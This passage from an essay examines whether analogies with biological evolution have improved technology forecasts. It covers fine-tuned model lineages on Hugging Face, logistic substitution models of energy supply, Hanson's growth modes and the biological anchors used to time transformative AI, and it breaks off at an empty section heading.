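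Natural languages are unusually well suited to tree-building, however. In *Modelling the Evolution of Programming Languages*, Crafa (2015) explains that linguists build their trees from about 200 basic words, such as "mother" and "sun", which people rarely borrow from other languages. Crafa doubts that a similar list would make sense for programming languages. Cornets have no obvious equivalent either, since makers copied even basic parts such as valves and bells.

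### Family trees of AI models

The history of AI models is easier to trace, because developers often record which model they started from. Many fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. One family, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, has 147 members in five generations.

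The researchers used each model's metadata as a substitute for DNA. This metadata is a short text that lists details such as the model's license, languages and task. They compared the terms in each pair of texts, giving more weight to rare terms. As expected, models from the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. But siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, were on average more like each other than like the parent.

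Random changes would usually make siblings less like each other than like their parent. Suppose every trait has a 10 percent chance of changing when a developer fine-tunes a model. A child then keeps 90 percent of its parent's traits on average. Two siblings would both keep only about 81 percent of those traits (0.9 × 0.9), and the same change would rarely occur in both by chance. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if they tend to change in the same way. For example, if the parent lists twenty languages and most of its children list only English, the children match each other better than they match the parent.

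The changes tended to go in particular directions. The license changed in 15 percent of about 320,000 pairs of parent and child. The researchers put the 20 most common licenses in the order that best fitted these changes, and 84 percent of the changes went forward along it, mostly from restrictive licenses to permissive ones. If the changes had no preferred direction, even the best order would fit only about half of them. Tasks changed in 23 percent of cases, and 95 percent of those changes followed a consistent order. The child's description was on average about half as long as the parent's.

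Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutations in AI models are fast and directed. However, selection acting on random mutations can also make siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. All twelve of Lenski's populations of bacteria evolved larger cells than their common ancestor, so they are closer to each other in cell size than to the ancestor, although nobody directed the mutations. The bacteria took many generations to do this, while a fine-tuned model is only one generation away from its parent. Developers must therefore be choosing many of the changes, unless they make a very large number of versions and publish only a few.

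Developers clearly choose the licenses for their modified models, sometimes in violation of the parent model's license. Google's Gemma license requires anyone who distributes a modified model to include a copy of the agreement, but developers most often replace it with a license that has no such requirement.

A more serious difficulty is that metadata are not much like DNA. A fine-tuned model mainly inherits its parent's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The metadata only describe the model, and a model labeled as English-only may still understand French. Software that fills in descriptions automatically can also make sibling models look more similar than they are. About 30 percent of models derived from others have descriptions that mention automatic generation.

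The study is therefore strong evidence about how developers label and license their models, but weak evidence about how the models' abilities change. Laufer and colleagues suggest studying the models' weights in future. The study also cannot show how tree-like the history of AI models is, because it left out merged models, which combine two or more parents. The researchers excluded them so that their comparisons would use true trees. They found that merging was much rarer than fine-tuning, but that could change.

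### Who selects, and for what

In the programming contests, selection was simple because people copied whichever program had the best score. It is often harder to explain why people prefer one technology to another. French and British cornet makers adopted piston valves, while German makers preferred rotary valves, although both work well. When the Courtois design went out of favor around 1900, the public seems to have wanted a more modern look rather than a better sound. Crafa adds that in software, a better design can fail to spread because one company dominates or because new products must stay compatible with older ones.

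Animals can have arbitrary preferences too, such as a peahen's taste for a showy tail. A deeper difference is that inventors have some idea of what people will select. A cornet maker tries to design something that musicians will buy, whereas a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. Makers therefore discard many poor designs before anyone can buy them. Similarly, Crafa notes that the people who design a programming language often help to decide whether it succeeds.

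Programming languages can also lack the variation that selection needs. Wolves in the same pack have slightly different eyesight, but every Java program has to follow the same rules or it won't run. The language changes when its designers release a new version, not because some variants gradually become more common. Crafa regards this as an unsolved problem for Darwinian explanations of programming languages.

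Copying also lets competitors catch up quickly, as Hanson pointed out about farming and industry. Courtois's rivals adopted his new bell almost immediately, so it became standard in Britain without their having to go out of business.

### How wide the gap is

Ricard Solé and colleagues, whose work Crafa draws on, compared the two kinds of evolution in detail. They argue that technology and life both show convergence, contingency and extinction, and that both reuse available parts. But people plan their designs, and a simple new component can completely change a technology's later course, whereas living things seldom replace an established solution. Radio makers gave up vacuum tubes for transistors within a few decades, while animals with eyes still detect light with opsins, as their common ancestor did more than half a billion years ago.

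The table compares technology with animals and adds the living things that most resemble technology in each respect.

| | Animals | Technology | Closest parallel in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Random mutations, mixed within a species | Deliberate changes that often fail, and parts from unrelated designs | Bacteria that take up genes from distant relatives |
| Inheritance | From parents | From anyone whose work people can copy, even long afterward | Plants that hybridize with other species |
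| Selection | Differences in survival and reproduction | Choices by users and buyers, which makers try to anticipate | Crops and dogs that people breed |

The last column makes the gap look narrower, because each difference is smaller for some living things than for others. But it doesn't help much with forecasts based on the human brain or the rise of complex animals, because those depend on how animals evolve, and animals differ from technology in all three respects.

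Findings that follow from variation, inheritance and selection of any kind can carry over from biology to technology. One is that a population can improve step by step if its members copy successes, even when nobody understands the whole design. Another is that large changes to a good design usually fail. Estimates of how long an improvement takes to appear or spread are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on random mutation and on inheritance only from parents.

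### Bursts with different causes

Technology does show the quiet periods and sudden bursts that Ziman thought might occur in any evolving system. In the contests, the best score often stayed the same for a while and then jumped. The Courtois model of cornet dominated for over forty years, then nearly vanished around 1900, and American makers brought out a great variety of new designs before the First World War.

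Eldredge compared the upheaval among cornets to the spread of mammals after the dinosaurs died out. In each case, new forms multiplied after the dominant ones had gone. But an asteroid impact probably killed off the dinosaurs, while the old cornets seem to have disappeared because tastes changed. American companies also changed their designs often to make last year's model look out of date. And they could copy each other's successes, whereas each lineage of mammals had to evolve its own adaptations.

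The jumps in the contests had another cause. Someone submitted a new approach that worked, and others abandoned the old one to copy it, without anything having to die out first. Miu and colleagues also doubt that the times between jumps count as periods without change, because tweaks improved the programs so much.

Some apparent bursts come from how people keep records. Hugging Face began recording when each model was created in March 2022, and it gave all older models the date when recording began. A graph of new models by date would therefore show an enormous burst that day, although nothing unusual happened. The first decades of US patents contain many new technology codes partly because inventors rushed to patent techniques that already existed.

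Chance can also produce bursts. If leaps happened at random, averaging one a day, more than a third of days would have none and about a quarter would have two or more. A run of quiet days followed by several leaps in one day would not need a special explanation.

A forecaster who knows only that bursts are common can expect more of them but can't predict when they will come. The evidence that would help predict the timing depends on what causes the bursts. If bursts in a field happen when people copy a new idea, it matters how much developers publish and how easily others can use it. If they happen when a dominant product loses favor, that product's sales are a better guide. If they happen at random, the length of the current quiet period doesn't help predict the next one.

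## Forecasting record: growth curves shared by biology and technology

Many technology forecasters have used equations that researchers first applied to populations of people, yeast and flies. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### One equation for genes and furnaces

Suppose two strains of bacteria share a flask and one multiplies slightly faster. Both grow exponentially, so the ratio of the faster strain to the slower one also grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between their growth rates. If f is the faster strain's share of the population, this ratio is f/(1 − f). Starting from a share of f₀, after a time t it is

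f/(1 − f) = f₀/(1 − f₀) × e^(st),

where s is the difference in growth rates. The share f then follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent. A favored gene variant spreads in this way if its advantage stays constant, although sexual reproduction can change the shape of the curve somewhat. A new kind of steel furnace does too, if the ratio of new steel to old steel rises by the same percentage every year. Furnaces have no offspring, but the equation only requires the ratio to grow at a constant rate.

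If s is 0.1 per year, a share takes about 92 years to grow from 1 to 99 percent. The ratio must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, which takes ln(9,801)/0.1 years. The share reaches only 10 percent after 24 years and passes 50 percent after 46.

This calculation works because a market share cannot exceed 100 percent. Someone forecasting total sales must also estimate the ceiling, and early sales are very little help in doing so. The table compares two products that each start with 1,000 users and follow logistic curves with the same rate, 0.1 per year, but different ceilings.

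| Year | Users if the ceiling is 100,000 | Users if the ceiling is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2,670 | 2,710 |
| 20 | 6,950 | 7,340 |
| 60 | 80,300 | 288,000 |
| 100 | 99,600 | 957,000 |

After ten years, both products are visibly growing by about 10 percent a year. Their ceilings differ by a factor of ten, but their numbers of users differ by less than 2 percent, a gap that one good or bad year could easily hide. The gap is small because a ceiling slows growth only in proportion to how much of it the product has already filled, which at first is almost nothing. Perfect data would separate the two curves, but a forecaster usually has to wait until growth visibly slows, and by then the forecast is much less useful.

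### Substitutions that followed the curve

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the logistic equation in 1838, and the American biologist Raymond Pearl rediscovered it in the 1920s. Pearl found that it described the growth of a single organism, yeast in a solution, and populations of fruit flies and people (Devezas 2005, *Evolutionary Theory of Technological Change*). In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches showed that hybrid corn had replaced traditional seed along S-shaped curves in many US states, starting a few years earlier in some than in others.

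Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, turned this into a general method. They assumed that once a new product has taken a few percent of the market from an old one, it will take the rest along a logistic curve. A forecaster then needs only two numbers, the rate of substitution and the date when the new product reaches half the market. Both can be estimated from early sales.

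The model fitted many past substitutions very well. In the United States, open-hearth furnaces had replaced the Bessemer process for making steel, and electric furnaces were replacing open hearths. Water-based paints were replacing oil-based ones, and turpentine made from paper-mill waste was replacing natural turpentine. Later data showed that the spread of oxygen furnaces followed the same kind of curve in Japan, the United States, West Germany and the Soviet Union, so the pattern did not depend on a market economy.

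In all of these examples the new product was winning, so they are good evidence about the shape of successful substitutions but weaker evidence that a substitution will finish once it has begun. A forecaster who sees a new product with 3 percent of its market doesn't know whether it will keep growing, as water-based paint did, or stall there. Products that stalled that early seldom appear in collections of substitutions.

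### Marchetti's forecasts of world energy

Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, applied the model to the world's energy supply. The idea came from biology, and he later recalled thinking that energy sources "might compete much as species in a biological niche". In *Primary Energy Substitution Models* (1975), he treated wood, coal, oil and gas as rival products, like brands of soap.

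Because the Fisher–Pry model allows for only two competitors, Marchetti needed another rule. Each energy source gains share along one logistic curve and later loses it along another. In between, the oldest source still growing gets whatever share the others leave, so its own share levels off and begins to fall. With this rule, the curves closely fitted more than a century of data, through two world wars and a depression. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, wrote that it was as though the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". A new source took about 100 years to go from 1 percent of the world's energy to 50 percent, a rate s of about 0.046 per year.

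They also tested the method on the past, using only data from 1900 to 1920 to calculate each source's share up to about 1970. The largest error they mention was about 7 percentage points, for natural gas. That is impressive for a forecast 50 years ahead, but the test was not quite fair. They had chosen the rule for handling several competitors by looking at how past substitutions went, so the method already contained some information about the years it was supposed to predict.

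For the following decades, Marchetti and Nakicenovic forecast that coal would decline quickly, natural gas would dominate, and solar energy and nuclear fusion would remain negligible for 50 years. They called these projections exploratory. The table shows the forecast and actual shares for the end of the century, as reported in *Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008), alongside recent shares.

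| Source | Forecast for about 2000 | Actual, about 2000 | Actual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10% | 25% | 28% |
| Oil | 25% | 37% | about 33% |
| Natural gas | 52% | 25% | about 25% |

Coal use was forecast to keep shrinking after 2000. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports that the world used a record 166 exajoules of coal in 2025, out of just over 600 exajoules of energy in total. The figure for gas is estimated from its growth that year, which was 2.4 exajoules, or 1.6 percent, according to DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Oil makes up the rest of the fossil share. Part of the difference from older figures arises because current statistics count only the electricity that wind and solar plants produce. Counting the fuel that power stations would have burned to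 produce the same electricity would make the renewable share larger, but coal would still supply about a quarter of the total.

Marchetti told an audience in 1974 that the choice was to "go nuclear or bust". When he and Nakicenovic wrote, nuclear power supplied only about 2 percent of the world's energy, too little for them to measure its long-term growth rate. They assumed a share of 6 percent in 2000, with 10 percent as an alternative. At the usual pace of a century to grow from 1 to 50 percent, a 6 percent share in 2000 would have become about 17 percent by 2025. The actual share was 5.2 percent.

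The forecast for solar energy did much better. Solar supplied only 1.7 percent of the world's energy in 2025, although its output had grown by 30 percent in a year. This growth will soon test another of Marchetti and Nakicenovic's claims, that new sources tend to grow unusually fast at first, with the help of outside money, and then slow down at 2 or 3 percent of the market. If the ratio of solar to all other energy keeps growing as fast as it did in 2025, solar will supply half of the total in about 17 years. If it slows to the old pace, that will take nearly 90 years. The same equation gives both answers, so choosing between them requires a judgment about solar panels, batteries and electricity grids.

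### Smil's criticism and attempts to repair the model

The energy scientist Vaclav Smil argued that Marchetti was wrong to think nobody could influence the system. Devezas and colleagues quote Smil's view that after 1973 substitution gave way to "largely stable energy shares with a minimal structural change". The causes he listed included the return of coal, the troubles of nuclear power, the collapse of the Soviet Union and China's surprising gains in efficiency. Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports that coal contributed more than any other source to the growth in energy supply between 1996 and 2005, when China was industrializing rapidly. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Energy Futures*, Smil has also said that long-term energy forecasts have always failed.

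Marchetti knew that the curves lacked an explanation and thought it didn't matter. "Laws work or don't work," he wrote, so the only reason to accept one was that it passed tests. But a forecaster can't learn from a fit to past data what has to stay the same for the fit to continue. Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978), in the summary of a longer version of the energy study, describe two possible explanations. One treats a technology's spread as many small, unconnected decisions, like the spread of flu. The other starts from the profits that each industry can reinvest. Both lead to logistic curves. But if profits set the pace, a change in the relative costs of coal and nuclear power should change the curves, while the flu explanation gives no particular reason to watch costs.

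The same problem exists in biology. In Lenski's experiment with E. coli, switching on the gene for CitT went from slightly useful to harmful and back to useful as other mutations accumulated. A biologist who extrapolated from its effect while it was harmful would have predicted that bacteria that eat citrate could never spread.

Devezas and colleagues tried to rescue the model by counting energy efficiency as another competitor. Suppose the economy gets 1.5 times as much output from each unit of energy as it did in 1960, and a fuel supplies 45 percent of the energy. They would divide the 45 percent by 1.5, leaving the fuel with 30 percent, and credit the other 15 points to efficiency. With this adjustment, the old substitution pattern seems to continue after 1973. However, they added this competitor after the forecast had failed, and they could have made other choices, even if it is reasonable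 to say that better windows compete with heating oil. They also combined oil and gas into one source because that made the history look more regular. With so much freedom to choose the competitors, a good fit is less surprising than it was in 1975.

Modis (2024) applied the same substitution model to data since 1965 and got a picture "significantly different" from that of the previous hundred years. The new forecast gives coal and oil combined, natural gas, and renewables about 30 percent of the market each by mid-century. Coal and oil still had about 60 percent in 2025, so their share would have to halve, which makes this forecast easy to check too.

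### Hanson's series of growth modes

Marchetti extended trends within one industry. Hanson extended a trend through the whole of human history and beyond it into the evolution of animals. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised in 2000, he used estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, over the past two million years. He described them as a series of modes, each with its own constant rate of growth, and placed the growth of animal brains before them. The version he preferred has these doubling times:

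| What grew | Doubling time | Times faster than the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Foraging economy | 224,000 years | about 150 |
| Farming economy | 909 years | about 250 |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | about 140 |

World product was actually doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He explained the difference by saying that the change from farming to industry was slow and only half complete.

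If the next mode is faster by one of the same three factors, its doubling time will be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". To date the change, he assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings of world product. Comparison with foraging and farming gave a start date of 1976 or 1996, before he published. Comparison with brains gave 2072, and another way of counting gave dates from 2067 to 2120. He concluded that a very dramatic change was likely within a century, if one takes the series seriously and faster modes are possible.

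Hanson tested the model by refitting it to pre-1900 data. It gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but predicted that world product would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold. Another version, a sum of four exponential curves, predicted 35-fold growth. This is a good result, but it only tests whether a forecaster in 1900 could have extended a mode that had already begun, while Hanson's forecast requires predicting a new mode from the earlier ones.

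In the preferred version of Hanson's model, industry overtakes farming in 2020, when the economy is growing by about 5.7 percent a year, halfway between the growth rates of the two modes. Apart from the pandemic, the world economy has been growing by roughly 3 to 4 percent a year. Hanson had warned that the model was less reliable about timing than about rates, and this discrepancy could be an error of timing, but the economy has not yet accelerated as he expected.

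So few transitions cannot support such a precise forecast. If the three factors are random draws from a single distribution, as Hanson assumed, the chance that a fourth falls outside their range is one half, whatever the distribution. It could miss by a little or a lot. One of the three factors also compares brains with economies, which Hanson admits are not directly comparable. Without that factor, the chance that the next draw falls outside the range of the remaining two is two thirds. Hanson also had only two population estimates for everything before 10,000 B.C.

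The forecast also depends heavily on how one combines the modes. The version that adds four curves together fits the data nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, but its next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Hanson had given a range of one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 message to a mailing list.

Other curves fitted to the same sort of history have already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population with a curve that reaches infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, but population growth later slowed. Hanson's best fit of that type reached infinity in 2004. He rejected it because it fitted much worse than a series of growth modes, and his model never predicts an infinite economy. But he extends the pattern to a kind of growth nobody has seen, and a close fit to the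 past is weak evidence that such growth will occur.

### Forecasts from technology's own history

Other forecasters have used only the past costs of a technology. Two rules are common. One generalizes Moore's law, which originally described the number of transistors on a chip, and says that costs fall by a constant percentage each year. The other, called Wright's law or the experience curve, says that costs fall by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. The two rules give the same forecast if total production grows exponentially. For example, if costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling, and total production doubles every three years, costs fall by about 7 percent a year.

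In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested these and other rules by making forecasts from the data available at past dates and comparing them with later data. They found that "Wright's law produces the best forecasts, but Moore's law is not far behind", as *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes them. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) repeated the comparison with a method that also predicts the size of the errors, and Wright's law again did only slightly better. When one rule was far off, the other usually was too, and in the same direction. At least for these technologies, then, knowing how much a factory has produced improves a forecast only a little over knowing the date.

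Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, focused on how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They applied the simpler rule, Moore's law, to 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and polystyrene. For each past year with enough data, they took the average change in cost over the previous five years and projected it up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

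In their model, the logarithm of the cost falls by a fixed amount each year, plus or minus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error is roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from future shocks, and no amount of past data reduces it. The second comes from misjudging the trend. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the two terms add up to 20 + 80 = 100 with 5 years of data, and 20 + 12 = 32 with 33 years of data. Most of the 32 comes from future shocks.

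The actual errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as in this simple version. One year's shock tends to continue into the next, and when Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the errors well across all 53 technologies. They chose the strength of the effect to fit those errors, but a single value worked for forecasts from 1 to 20 years ahead. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though they had less data there.

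They then forecast the price of solar panels, which had fallen from $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013 (all prices are in 2013 dollars). If the price keeps falling by about 10 percent a year, it will be about $0.15 in 2030. The method also gives a 5 percent chance that the price will be higher in 2030 than in 2013, and a 95 percent chance that it will be between about 2 cents and $1.20. This is much less precise than a forecast to the nearest week, but buyers of solar panels can use these probabilities to judge how far to trust it.

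The way Farmer and Lafond chose technologies weakens their test. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results hardly changed when they left out different data. Experts did badly at forecasting technology costs. For decades, their forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three.

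Cost curves are also used to forecast only a technology's price, whereas Marchetti forecast its share of the market. The price of solar panels fell more than 2,000-fold between 1956 and 2013, yet they still supply only a small share of the world's energy. To predict how many people will use a technology, a forecaster also needs to know what it competes with and what else it requires, such as storage and power lines.

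Exponential trends may not suit every measure of progress either. Economists usually assume that total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain, grows by a constant percentage each year. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) tested forecasts of productivity and found strong evidence, across countries and periods, that it grows by a constant amount instead, and that assuming this gives better long-term forecasts. Starting from 100, adding 2 a year gives 200 after 50 years, while growing by 2 percent a year gives 269. An earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), found that the yearly amount itself had increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Productivity is not the same as world product, so these findings don't refute Hanson's model, but they show that the history of growth can be divided quite differently,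 with no exponential modes.

### Whether the biology improved a forecast

Devezas argues that biology has given technology forecasters more than a metaphor. They took the logistic equation from the study of populations, and he suggests that it works for both flies and innovations because both involve the transmission of information. He is right about the history. Marchetti might never have thought of fitting logistic curves to coal and oil if he had not had competing species in mind, and such borrowing can save researchers decades of work.

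The second claim is harder to support, because logistic curves also describe chemical reactions in which a product speeds up its own formation. The curve appears whenever the rate of growth is proportional both to the amount that has already changed and to the amount left to change. The equation fits the growth of yeast, but this doesn't guarantee that a technology meets the same condition.

None of these forecasts became more accurate because of a fact about living things. Fisher and Pry took their rates from sales, and Marchetti took his from energy statistics. Hanson did use a biological measurement, the growth of brains, but it supplied one of only three factors in a forecast that nobody can yet confirm. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts, which have the best-tested estimates of error, use a random walk and past prices. To show that biology improves accuracy, someone would have to run their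 kind of test with and without biological information and find smaller errors with it.

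## Forecasting record: AI predictions from brains and natural selection

Unlike coal and steel, AI has a counterpart in the body. For decades the human brain was forecasters' only example of general intelligence, so many of them based estimates on brains and evolution. Some tried to predict when AI would match people, and others what such AI would be like.

### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec assumed that a computer needs roughly as much processing power as a brain to do what a brain does. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated this power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. A human retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions per second. The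 brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec then extended the trend in computer prices. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his figure, but nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine to imitate one person. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their computers cost about $1,000, which he expected to happen in the 2020s.

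The calculation assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina. Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the computing power Moravec had estimated for a brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured the fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would also have seemed plausible.

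In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and predicted that a supercomputer that fast and human-level AI would both arrive by about 2010. Yudkowsky (2021) notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the supercomputer arrived in 2008. Human-level AI did not arrive by 2010, as engineers had the hardware but did not know what program to run on it.

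### Cotra's six anchors

Modern AI systems learn their abilities in training, which takes far more computing than running the finished system for a second. So in 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked when a project could afford to *train* a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft report is more than 200 pages long, and Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains it step by step.

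Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations the training would take with 2020 methods. She used six biological anchors, which are estimates of how much computing AI needs, based on a brain, a lifetime of learning or the whole of evolution. She weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | Typical estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
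| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

The evolution anchor estimates the total computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) quotes the calculation. Because most animals have always been tiny, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor resembled a nematode, a worm with a very small nervous system, and that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. At about 10,000 operations per second each, they performed about 10²⁵ operations per second in total. Over a billion years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds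 (more exactly 3 × 10¹⁶), that comes to about 10⁴¹ operations.

The lifetime anchor counts only the computation one brain does from birth to age 32, about a billion seconds. Epoch AI puts this at 10²⁷ operations before Cotra's adjustments and 10²⁸ after. The lifetime anchor is ten trillion times smaller than the evolution anchor because it treats a newborn's brain as untrained rather than as the product of a billion years of training. Neither assumption is clearly right, since babies inherit a good deal from evolution but have to learn to read.

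The three anchors in the middle of the range assume a network that does about as much computing per second as a brain. How much training it needs depends on the "effective horizon length", roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the system better or worse. This may be a second of reading for a system that predicts the next word, or years for one that plans a career. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds and called the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the AXRP podcast, she said that the model's estimate of the computing required spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

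The other half of the forecast is about money and involves no biology. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. Together, these trends multiply the useful computing in the largest run by about 2.5 every year after 2025.

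Combining the two halves gave an 8 percent chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040 (Stein-Perlman 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). Two of her reasons were unrelated to brains. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, she wrote that AI might only need to automate AI research, because the improved systems could then automate everything else. She had also underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computing a dollar bought in 2020.

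### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks that even a careful estimate of this kind can't predict when AI will arrive. The date depends on how much computing people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes given that knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. Evolution works nothing like engineering, and biology supplies just one data point, the amount of computing that evolution needed.

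Yudkowsky illustrates the point with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI should have arrived when computers could first draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons clearly use energy differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that comparing their computation only seems more reasonable because people understand it less. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A chip can do billions of steps one after another, and some tasks take far fewer operations that way. Engineers might need fewer operations than a brain uses to build a mind, or many more, depending on how well they know what they are doing.

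Cotra's defenders replied that computing is a better measure than electricity because AI systems keep improving as developers train them with more of it. This is a good reply, but its evidence comes from AI, and someone who knew nothing about neurons could have plotted the same improvement. That person would have lacked a target amount of computing, and the dispute is over whether the brain provides one.

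The defenders also said the report was meant to set a rough upper limit. If a laboratory could afford as much computing as all of evolution used, it could presumably get intelligence by brute force, and somebody would probably have found a cheaper way by then. Epoch AI likewise calls the date when training one giant model becomes affordable a "soft upper bound" on when AI arrives, because it considers such training an unusually brute-force route.

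Such a limit is useful against someone who is sure that human-level AI is centuries away. But we can't infer from it how much earlier AI will come, which is what most people want to know. The evolution anchor may also be too low to be a secure limit. It includes the computation done by the worms' neurons but not the soil, weather and predators that decided which worms survived, and a laboratory rerunning evolution would have to simulate some of that. It also counts the computation in the one history known to have succeeded, which, because of an observation selection effect, could have been much less than a typical attempt would need.

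For the anchors that require less computation, the limit holds only if methods like those of 2020 can reach human-level AI. Yudkowsky doubted that they could. He suspected that the design of the language model GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

### How the dates have turned out

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of computing. But useful computing, which also counts better algorithms, grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that she and a later version of her model had expected for these years. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which became about 3 times as efficient each year instead of the forecast of about 1.3 times. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the middle of Cotra's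 range, takes about 22 years at the forecast rate and 12 at the actual rate.

Cotra had based the figure for algorithms mainly on one study of programs that recognize images. The study found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that, because researchers can aim directly at a clear benchmark and nobody had a benchmark for transformative AI. Later research suggested that she should have assumed faster progress, because the image task was easy, with most of the simple improvements already made, and progress was much faster on hard tasks. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

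Extending these trends lets us compare her model with the present. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10²³ operations. If the largest runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, they reached about 7 × 10²⁶ operations by 2026. With the better algorithms, such a run would be equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁹ operations using 2020 methods. That is some 50 times the lifetime anchor, but it falls short of the short-horizon anchor by a factor of about 200 and of the evolution anchor by a factor of 200 billion.

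The largest training runs probably passed the lifetime anchor around the end of 2024, and no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution followed. That counts against the anchor, though Cotra gave it only 5 percent of the weight in her forecast. With a lower estimate of the brain's computing speed, the anchor would have failed sooner. One reader of her 2022 update multiplied a billion seconds by 10¹⁴ operations per second and got 10²³ operations for a lifetime, a third of what GPT-3 had used. The higher anchors have not yet been tested.

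Current models can still do a lot. Early in 2026, Astral Codex Ten wrote that they could complete tasks that take people nearly a day. By the end of the year, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Astral Codex Ten concludes from the growing length of tasks that AI models can complete that the short-horizon anchor was too low. This seems to mix up two meanings of "horizon". Cotra's horizon is how much experience a developer needs to judge a change during training, while task length measures what the finished model can do. Developers have trained models largely to predict the next word, which gives almost immediate feedback, and some of those models now work for a day at a time. If anything, this suggests that training with shorter horizons can achieve more than Cotra feared.

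Many current forecasts are earlier than Cotra's. Astral Codex Ten puts most of them between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). Legg and Cotra are predicting somewhat different things, since Minimal AGI could exist for years before it changed the economy as much as steam power did. DeepMind is also trying to build such a system. Cotra's model gave AI about a one in twelve chance of transforming the world by 2030.

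### A right date and a right mechanism

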